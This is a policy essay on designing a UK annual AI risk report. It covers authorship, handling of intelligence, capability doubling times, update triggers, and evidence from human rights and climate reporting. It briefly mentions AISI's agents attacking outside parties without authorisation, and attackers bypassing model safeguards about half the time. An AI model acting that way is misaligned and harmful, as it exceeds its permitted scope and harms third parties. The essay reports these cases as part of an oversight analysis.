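Much of what the British government knows about foreign AI projects probably comes from the United States, which may not want the nine politicians on Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) to read it. Ministers can already withhold intelligence from the ISC if the foreign government that supplied it refuses consent. If the United States refused often, the annex would leave out much of this intelligence, and the committee might not realise it was incomplete.

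The count of missing items in subsection (11) would at least prevent that mistake. Home Office officials could also ask permission to show the ISC each piece of intelligence when it arrives, instead of seeking consent for a year's worth just before the report is due. None of this would help if the partner refused. Britain would then have to choose between its supply of intelligence and its parliament's oversight, and most Home Secretaries would choose the intelligence.

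#### The work of reviewing secrets

Reviews take up the time of the few people who understand the intelligence. Sources may also worry that their information will be released when it is reviewed. The American rules on classified documents partly avoid these problems by setting long periods, normally ten years and up to 25 for more sensitive material. Those periods are too long for AI, where a test result can lose its importance in months.

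After two years, officials could probably release most test scores and many details of old incidents. They could renew the protection for anything still sensitive as often as necessary, explaining each renewal to the ISC in one sentence. They could also review items as a group if releasing them would do the same kind of harm, such as all the questions from one test.

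## Who should write the report, and how often?

Clause 31 of ControlAI's draft allows the Home Secretary to pass enforcement powers to another public authority, but the clause doesn't cover the annual international report. AISI could still draft the technical parts, though the Home Secretary would decide which of its findings to keep.

A minister has to write some of the report, because nobody else can state Britain's negotiating objectives or commit the government to fixing a contingency plan by March. The Home Secretary also receives intelligence from MI5 and has to answer MPs' questions in the Commons. But much of the report is about the Home Secretary's own performance, and a minister who spent the year on fruitless meetings has a reason to exaggerate what they achieved.

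The Home Office may also be the wrong department. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the science department, which had housed the AI Security Institute, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's website still placed it in the old department at the end of November. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government drives AI strategy, and Burnham leads the diplomacy. A Home Secretary writing the report would have to collect the test results from one office and the account of the negotiations from another.

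Parliament could instead give the duty to the Prime Minister, who already publishes the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's report. Burnham would have easy access to most of the material, though he would also be judging his own Manchester Compact.

### AISI as the author

AISI knows the technical evidence better than any minister. It has more than 100 technical staff and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. But it appears to have no legal independence. The government once promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AISI still had no statutory power, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Alex Sobel,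 who introduced the Bill, chairs the committee.

AISI lacks power over companies and protection from ministers, and these are separate problems. Parliament could solve the first by giving AISI a right to test models, but a minister could still tell it not to publish the results.

This has happened to AISI's American counterpart, which is part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 the White House removed the agency's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The staff kept testing models, so officials still had evidence that the public no longer received.

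AISI has been freer than that. In 2026 it published an account of how its agents had attacked outsiders without authorisation, and later an analysis of why the model had done it. Still, if AISI wrote the annual report, it would have to decide how much space to give its own accident.

Being close to ministers also has advantages. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and split her time between the two jobs, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). An institute with someone in Downing Street can get a warning to the Prime Minister quickly. Transformer judges that AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart. But an adviser who helps make a policy is badly placed to report on whether it worked.

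The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* proposes turning AISI into an independent arm's-length body with no regulatory powers, which ministers would fund but not run. That would make AISI a much better author for the risk assessment. But it would still know little about private negotiations with Washington or Beijing, and it couldn't promise that the police or the army would change their plans.

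### A panel of outside experts

Independent experts can contradict a minister without risking their jobs. Such experts write the *International AI Safety Report*. Its November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Those governments' nominees gave only technical feedback.

A panel doesn't need a large organisation of its own. AISI employed eight of the thirteen people in the secretariat for that update, which suggests that officials can support authors who don't answer to a minister. The arrangement depends on trust, because whoever gathers the evidence can influence what the authors see.

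Panel members for the annual international report would need security clearance to read intelligence about foreign AI projects. However, a member who disagreed with the Home Secretary because of a secret document could say publicly that they disagreed, but not why.

### The Climate Change Committee

In climate policy, Britain already divides this kind of work between experts and ministers. The *Climate Change Act 2008* set up the Climate Change Committee, an independent public body that advises on cutting emissions and reports to Parliament each year on progress. Its report is normally due by 30 June, or by 15 July in certain years. The latest, *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), reached Parliament on 24 June.

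*The Committee on Climate Change*, Part 2 of the Act, then requires the minister to lay a response "to the points raised" by 15 October, after consulting the devolved governments on a draft. The response need not accept any of the committee's advice.

The committee can also criticise the reply. The government answered on 15 October 2019, the last permitted day, and the committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, said that day that ministers had "a plan for a plan". His remark appears in the Committee on Climate Change's *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report* (2019).

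Ministers have since been slower. They can extend the deadline by an order that takes effect unless Parliament votes against it, so a late reply may still be lawful.

- **The 2022 report:** the government's reply, the UK government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023), is dated 30 March 2023, five and a half months after the usual deadline.
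- **The 2023 report:** the minister extended the deadline to 31 October.
- **The 2024 report:** a newly elected government replied about five months after taking office in July, with the UK government's *Accelerating to net zero*.
- **The 2025 report:** the reply, the UK government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025), is dated 29 October, two weeks after the usual deadline.

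The change of government explains some of the delay in 2024, but a deadline that ministers can extend every time is weak. An AI law should cap the extension at a few weeks.

### Would that arrangement suit AI?

A panel would be fairly well suited to writing the risk assessment and making recommendations. The minister would write the rest of the report and reply to each recommendation. In its November report on AI safety, the Commons business committee proposed a similar division for regulation. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and*.

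Because the law limits emissions, the climate committee could report in 2024 that credible plans covered only a third of the cuts needed to meet the 2030 target. Nobody has set a comparable limit for AI, so an AI panel could report that a model's cyber skills had doubled, but not how close Britain was to being safe. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it identifies. Until ministers define these harms and thresholds, the panel could measure progress by counting overdue actions, such as those meant to apply lessons from exercises.

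Climate data are also easier to get. Statisticians can estimate most of Britain's emissions from fuel use and other records, while the best evidence on AI belongs to a few American companies or to intelligence agencies. If companies thought an outspoken panel would embarrass them, they might give AISI less information. The panel would therefore need a legal right to information, or at least the right to publicly name the companies that refused to provide it.

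The climate timetable is too slow for AI. The report is due by 30 June and the government's reply by 15 October. A gap of about three and a half months hardly matters for emissions, but the length of tasks that AI models can handle could nearly double in that time. The panel should give ministers its draft early enough for their reply to appear in the same document.

### How quickly the findings age

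METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete, usually at a 50% success rate. AISI based its estimated doubling time of 4.2 months on METR's figures for 80% success.

If a measure doubles every *d* months, then over a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The table rounds AISI's figure to four months. For comparison, it also uses eight months, the rate that the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in December 2025 for some cyber tasks.

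| Age of the evidence | Growth if *d* = 4 | Growth if *d* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 4.8 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 8 times |

A small error in *d* matters more as the lag grows. If *d* is 4.2 months instead of four, growth over 18 months falls from about 23-fold to just under 20-fold. The bottom row is not a forecast, because the rate could also change.

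An annual report can easily leave MPs relying on evidence that is 18 months old. Suppose the Home Secretary uses evidence up to the last day of the reporting period and lays the report six months later. The newest evidence is then six months old on publication and 18 months old by the time the next report appears. If a model could reliably do one-hour tasks when officials stopped collecting evidence, the best models might by then manage tasks of almost 23 hours.

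### Longer tasks and greater risk

A 23-fold rise in task length doesn't mean the danger has risen 23-fold. METR's tasks are mostly tidy software tasks with clear scoring, whereas an attacker has to deal with confusing networks and defenders who respond. The harm also depends on who can use the model, what they want, how good its safeguards are, and whether defenders have the same tools. Defenders could use models that complete longer tasks to fix more software faults, which might reduce the risk.

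Risk can also rise faster than the measure. If an attack needs 32 steps, a model that always fails at step 30 never causes the intended damage, but a small improvement may let it finish. The report should therefore use the growth figure as a guide to how soon to test again, but not as a substitute for judging how much harm is likely.

### Updates between full reports

The International AI Safety Report's team faced the same problem in 2025. It published a full report in January and two shorter updates late in the year. The first update covered new capabilities and risks, including progress in mathematics, coding and working without supervision. The second, in November, covered safeguards. In it, Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time, and that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than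 double the number a year earlier.

Each update covered one subject, so the authors didn't have to revise the whole report. But both came late in the year, and the next full edition followed in February. A midyear update would have done more to shorten the gap between publications.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes much more often. Its blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists about 40 posts between February and late October 2026, from tests of new models to partnership announcements. An MP could learn a great deal from them, but would have to work out alone which ones changed the overall picture, unless a short official update explained it.

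ControlAI's draft already requires more frequent reviews of domestic risks. Before making rules on precursor skills, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" that explains the dangers the rules address and why they should work. Under clause 13(7), the Home Secretary must review this assessment whenever the rules change materially, and at least every six months. The same officials could update the international figures during each review. Otherwise, they might discover in month six that a danger had grown but have no duty to tell MPs about its international aspects until after month twelve.

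### Deadlines and triggers

Clause 35 should require the minister to lay the report within three months of the end of the reporting period. If officials also published a mid-year update one month after collecting its figures, MPs' newest evidence would never be more than nine months old. If the measure doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 4.8 in that time. Without the update, the evidence could be 15 months old, and the measure would have grown by a factor of about 13. Officials could shorten the lag further by adding test results from the last few weeks before publication.

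Some events need to be reported before the mid-year update. The draft sets one useful precedent by requiring a Home Secretary who renews an emergency direction against an AI company to lay the reasons before Parliament. But the first direction can last six months, and the Home Secretary need not tell Parliament about it.

The law should require a short supplement when the Home Secretary gives an emergency direction, when an event such as the Hugging Face attack disproves an assumption in the preparedness plans, or when AISI loses access to a leading company's models. Reports of such a loss appeared in autumn 2026, but ministers never confirmed its extent, as The Indian Express noted.

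If test results trigger a supplement, it would be better to base the trigger on the levels of concern in the risk assessment, such as a model defeating a simulated network with active defences, than on a set rise in scores. If scores double every four months, a supplement for every doubling would appear three times a year, and readers might soon stop paying attention. A supplement for every eightfold rise would appear once a year and add nothing to the annual report.

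The minister shouldn't be the only person who can decide that a trigger has been met. The public saw the AISI letter of November 2026, an unscheduled warning, because Burnham chose to release it. If the panel could demand a supplement, a less willing Prime Minister would have to publish something.

An unexpected supplement also tells foreign governments and criminals that something has happened. In an emergency, the minister could send the details to the ISC at once and publish a page of general findings. These provisions could follow the earlier sketch for clause 35:

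> (14) A panel of independent experts with security clearance must write the assessment required by subsection (2)(a).
>
> (15) The Secretary of State must lay the report within three months of the end of the reporting period, with a reply to each of the panel's recommendations. The Secretary of State may extend this period once, by up to 30 days.
>
> (16) The panel must update the main figures in its assessment halfway through each reporting period, and the Secretary of State must lay the update within one month.
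>
> (17) The Secretary of State must lay a supplement within 14 days of giving an emergency direction, revising the preparedness plans because an assumption has failed, learning that AISI has lost access to a leading developer's models, or receiving a request from the panel.
>
> (18) Subsections (7) to (13) apply to updates and supplements as they apply to the report, except that the Secretary of State may send the Committee the annex on the day of publication.

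### Why not a full report every quarter?

More frequent full reports would be simpler and would avoid arguments about triggers, but they would take up a lot of experts' time. Even the International AI Safety Report's second update names 50 people as chair, writers, senior advisers and secretariat, plus an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries and three international organisations. Many of these people probably spent only a few hours on it, though.

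Suppose a full annual report takes 20 specialists three months each, or 60 months of work. For an institute with 100 technical staff, that is 5% of the year's working time. Four full reports a year would take 20%. One full report, a mid-year update that takes six people a month, and two supplements that each take four people two weeks would take about 70 months of work, or just under 6%. These numbers are guesses, but the difference would still be large if a full report took half as long.

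The people who can write the assessment also test the models. If they spent a fifth of their time on reports, they would have fewer new results to report. Officials would also have to check every edition for secrets, and checking a report that covers a shorter period doesn't take much less time.

Most of what the report covers changes too slowly for a quarterly edition. The draft requires only two ministerial meetings a year, and officials might need several months to act on the lessons of one exercise. A quarterly report would repeat much of its text on diplomacy and planning, and MPs would have to search for the few new paragraphs.

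## Do recurring government reports change what governments do?

An annual report takes up months of experts' time, which is worth it only if someone acts differently as a result. This could happen in four ways:

- Officials who have to publish a figure must first collect it.
- MPs, journalists and campaigners get a text that they can quote and check.
- Other governments can compare it with their own reports and learn from the differences.
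- A minister who promised something in one report has to explain in the next why it hasn't happened.

AI reports are too new for anyone to have tested whether they change what governments do. The best evidence comes from human rights treaties, whose members have been reporting on themselves since 1970.

### Reports on torture

Governments that have joined the UN Convention Against Torture must report on their own conduct at least every four years. A committee of independent experts questions their officials, compares the official account with those of campaign groups, and publishes recommendations, but it can't punish anyone.

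Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, followed 154 member states from 1988 to 2014 to see whether these reviews reduced abuse. They measured abuse with a score that combines evidence on torture, state killings, disappearances and similar violations. A higher score means better protection, zero is the average for all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation.

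Countries that report may differ from those that don't, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. Creamer and Simmons first estimated how likely each country was to go through a review in each year, given its wealth, population, political system, treaty commitments, past abuses and past reviews. They then gave more weight to unexpected cases, such as a country that went through a review when similar countries usually did not. This makes the two groups more alike on these factors.

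One additional review raised a country's score by an estimated 0.235 two years later, a result that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01). This figure reflects the cumulative effect of repeated reviews. The estimate for a single review on its own was 0.150, barely distinguishable from zero, and indistinguishable from it in some versions of the analysis. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was purging the leadership of the army and police.

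### Could selection explain the result?

A president who wants reform might both submit an honest report and purge the police. Researchers could then mistake the effect of the purge for an effect of the report, because no data set measures how much a government wants to reform.

Creamer and Simmons tested how large such a hidden difference could be before their result lost statistical significance. If the reviewed countries would have scored 0.1 higher anyway, for reasons missing from the data, the result would be at the limit of significance at the usual 5% level. With a hidden difference of 0.16, it would still be significant at the 10% level. These margins are small compared with Argentina's gain in a single year, so selection could explain a good part of the effect.

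Some evidence also counts against that explanation. A country's earlier human rights record did not predict whether it would report. Countries that never reported started with better scores than the others, but countries that took part in reviews eventually overtook them. All the groups improved over the period, though.

The study also can't show what a report would achieve without questioning, because the reports it covers went to a committee that questioned their authors. This matters for clause 35 because ControlAI's draft requires a report but provides for no review of it. The reviews in the study were also years apart, and nobody knows whether the effects of yearly reviews would accumulate faster.

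### What changed in the reports

In a second article, *The Proof is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons (2020) looked at how reporting might work. They read every government report under four treaties, covering torture, women's rights, children's rights, and civil and political rights. They scored each report for candour, useful statistics, and how well it answered the treaty committee's previous criticisms. They did not test whether any of these qualities caused governments to treat people better.

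There is fairly good evidence that reporting makes officials collect data. In 1990 fewer than 10% of the reports on civil and political rights contained statistics about results. The share rose clearly between about 1995 and 2005, and nearly all reports on women and children now include such statistics. Nobody can tell how accurate the figures are, but campaigners can challenge a published number.

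Critics use the reports. Between 2007 and 2014, the UN Committee against Torture typically received more than five alternative reports for each official one. Local newspapers in Latin America wrote more about the torture and women's rights reviews in the years they took place, and often criticised the government. Argentine legislators cited the committee when they called for prison reform. Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America partly because its press and campaign groups were free enough to use the reviews in this way, so similar public pressure is less likely in a stable dictatorship.

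There is also some evidence that comparison between countries influences governments. Governments are more likely to report if their neighbours do, and committee members pass ideas from one country to another. One member told Chile that Argentina had begun to prosecute human traffickers under its money-laundering laws. Creamer and Simmons also found that governments had become better at responding to earlier criticism, which suggests that a published recommendation is harder to ignore when it comes up again.

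Jasper Krommendijk's study of countries more like Britain is less encouraging. He interviewed officials in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland, and concluded that they were generally unwilling to learn much from the process. Civil servants in a rich democracy may feel that they already know their own problems, which could lead a department to treat the report as a chore. On AI this confidence would be misplaced, because companies hold so many of the facts.

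### Do governments send their reports?

Many governments report late or not at all. At the end of 2017, 62 of the 162 members of the torture convention (38%) were behind on their reports, including Somalia, which was 26 years late. Of the 62, 25 had never sent a first report and 37 had a later one overdue.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but since 1987 its members have had a political commitment to submit yearly returns on matters such as high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks of disease. By the early 2020s, roughly half of them submitted one in a given year. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, describe doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate. They also found that few people analyse the returns and that many are closed to the public. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*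 page lists the countries that have reported, but readers can open a return only if the government that submitted it agrees.

The forms also predate the use of CRISPR for gene editing. Members last changed them in 2011, and only slightly, according to a United Nations official at a meeting in August 2025. An AI reporting form could become outdated much sooner, so Parliament should let the report's authors add questions without a new law.

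The Paris Agreement on climate change has done better. Its members had to submit their first "biennial transparency reports", on their emissions and progress towards their targets, by 31 December 2024. *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) found that two months later 105 had done so and 90 had not. *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that a UN official gave a total of 103 in June 2025, so the two counts must have used different methods.

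By July 2026 only 14 countries had mandatory reports outstanding, down from 90, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). That fall exaggerates the progress, because the poorest countries and small island states may report when they choose and the committee doesn't count them as late. Some reports also contain less detail than others, because developing countries that lack the capacity are allowed to provide less. Counting submissions doesn't measure their quality, so Pingault and Martius devised a way to score the reports on their data and on how governments had organised the work.

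The Paris Agreement's compliance committee publishes how many reports are missing. In June 2026 the UN's climate chief urged the 15 countries that had not yet submitted theirs to do so "without delay", in the UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement*. By the committee's next meeting, the number had fallen by one. Countries that do report face questions from other countries. A record 37 presented their reports at a session in June 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026).

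### Reports to Congress

A domestic law does not guarantee regular reports either. Since 1986, the law has required American presidents to send Congress a national security strategy every year. Bill Clinton published seven in eight years, but his successors together published only seven in the next 25. The law sets no penalty for missing a year, and Congress seldom objected much when presidents did.

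The American intelligence agencies' yearly threat assessment shows what can happen when a report embarrasses its readers. In January 2019 the agencies' chiefs told the Senate that North Korea was unlikely to give up its nuclear weapons and that Iran was not then building one. President Trump, who had been saying otherwise, suggested that they "go back to school". In 2020 there was no public hearing and no published assessment. Congress then required the assessment by law, and it has appeared every year since. One case can't prove that the law made the difference, particularly as a new president took office a few weeks after it passed, but it is a good reason not to rely on custom to keep a report going.

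Congress has also tried to make missing reports easier to spot. In December 2022 it passed a law creating a public website for the reports it requires. The office that runs the site must list, as far as practicable, any reports that agencies have failed to submit. In Britain, clause 35 sets no deadline, so nobody could say for certain that a report was missing.

### The case that reporting is useless

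Some critics of human rights reporting call it a ritual, in which officials concentrate on producing the document and forget its purpose. Reporting under an American law on "conflict minerals" began this way. From 2014, companies had to disclose each year whether their minerals came from mines controlled by armed groups in or around the Congo. In most of the early reports, companies said they couldn't tell. But the requirement also led some companies to investigate their suppliers, and auditors learned to certify mines as free of armed groups.

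Creamer and Simmons accept that reporting can become a ritual, but reply that human rights reports have generally become more candid and responsive. This answers only part of the objection, because their scores measure the text of the reports, and a government can learn to write better reports without improving its prisons. A British report on AI should therefore be judged by whether the government acts on the items in it, for example by how many lessons from emergency exercises are overdue for implementation.

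Ministers can also slant a report. The Soviet Union submitted returns under the Biological Weapons Convention from 1987 while running an enormous secret germ-weapons programme. Creamer and Simmons found that democracies usually admitted shortcomings when reporting on torture, while autocracies often didn't. The researchers argue that even an evasive report can help, because it gives campaigners an occasion to publish what the government left out.

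That reply is weaker for AI. A prisoner can describe what happened in a cell, but very few people outside the companies and the intelligence agencies can contradict a minister about a secret training run. Governments' tendency to over-classify makes this worse. The independent panel and the ISC would have to do much of the work that campaign groups do in human rights.

The objection about duplication is easier to answer. AISI already tests models, and the International AI Safety Report already reviews the science. When governments that had to report under several treaties made the same complaint, UN officials let them submit background information once, in a document shared by all the committees. The annual international report could likewise cite AISI's results and use its own pages for diplomacy, contingency plans and the judgements that nobody else publishes. Reporting fatigue seems to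 be less of a problem than critics expect. In the human rights system, governments that report once are no less likely to report again, and a lack of administrative capacity explains missing reports better than the burden of several treaties does.

### Could a report speed up a race?

A report on what rivals can do might persuade a government to build dangerous systems faster. For example, Congress requires an annual report from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body whose twelve members are chosen by congressional leaders of both parties. The first recommendation in its November 2024 report was that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as AI that would match or surpass people at every mental task. The commission also recommended long-term government contracts for leading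 AI companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed.

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the Commission had given little evidence that China was itself racing to build AGI. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would not ignore such a project and might sabotage it or start its own.

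Congress did not create the programme in the following year. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools, government data and the Energy Department's supercomputers. His order repeated the comparison to the Manhattan Project to describe the mission's urgency and ambition, but the mission was for scientific research and didn't set out to build AGI. In its defence law for 2026, Congress only told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study more advanced AI, including AGI.

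So the recommendation did not directly produce the race it called for. It may still have made racing more respectable, but nobody has measured that effect. The Commission's influence would be hard to isolate because American companies were already spending heavily on AGI and politicians were already talking about beating China.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a more worrying precedent. American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, the intelligence agencies put the number at 10 to 25, and the true figure was probably four. The false estimates had hastened the American build-up, which continued after they were corrected, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. But secrecy had helped prolong the error, because President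 Eisenhower would not reveal the spy flights that gave him reason to doubt the gap.

To help reduce this danger, the risk assessment in a British report should separate what a foreign laboratory has done from what it might be trying to do, and report accidents and weak safeguards in friendly countries alongside those in China. An assessment that counted only Chinese chips and test scores would read as a record of who is winning. The report should also leave it to ministers to recommend how fast Britain or its allies should build AI, since ministers have to answer for those recommendations.

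### Which features have evidence behind them?

| Feature | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Repeated reviews went with better human rights scores in a study of 154 countries, though selection may explain part of the gain | The best supported of the four |
| Fixed template | Human rights reports became fuller while the UN was standardising its guidelines, but much of the rise in statistics came first. Fixed forms have not made the biological weapons returns complete | Some support; useful mainly for comparing one year with the next |
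| Required reply | Governments increasingly respond to human rights committees. British ministers answer the Climate Change Committee, sometimes late. Neither fact shows that the replies changed policy | Plausible |
| Public record of missing reports | The UN publishes lists for torture and biological weapons, and many reports are still missing. Pressure on late countries under the Paris Agreement had little immediate effect | Plausible as an aid to reviewers; weak on its own |

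Creamer and Simmons advise against giving governments grades, because officials might concentrate on avoiding a low mark. They prefer a few specific recommendations, put to the officials who would have to carry them out. For clause 35, this would mean taking evidence from the people who run AISI's tests and the emergency exercises, as well as from the Home Secretary.

The torture committee has also begun to review governments that never send a first report. If the Home Secretary misses the due date, Parliament could likewise still hold the hearing and let the expert panel publish its assessment on that date.
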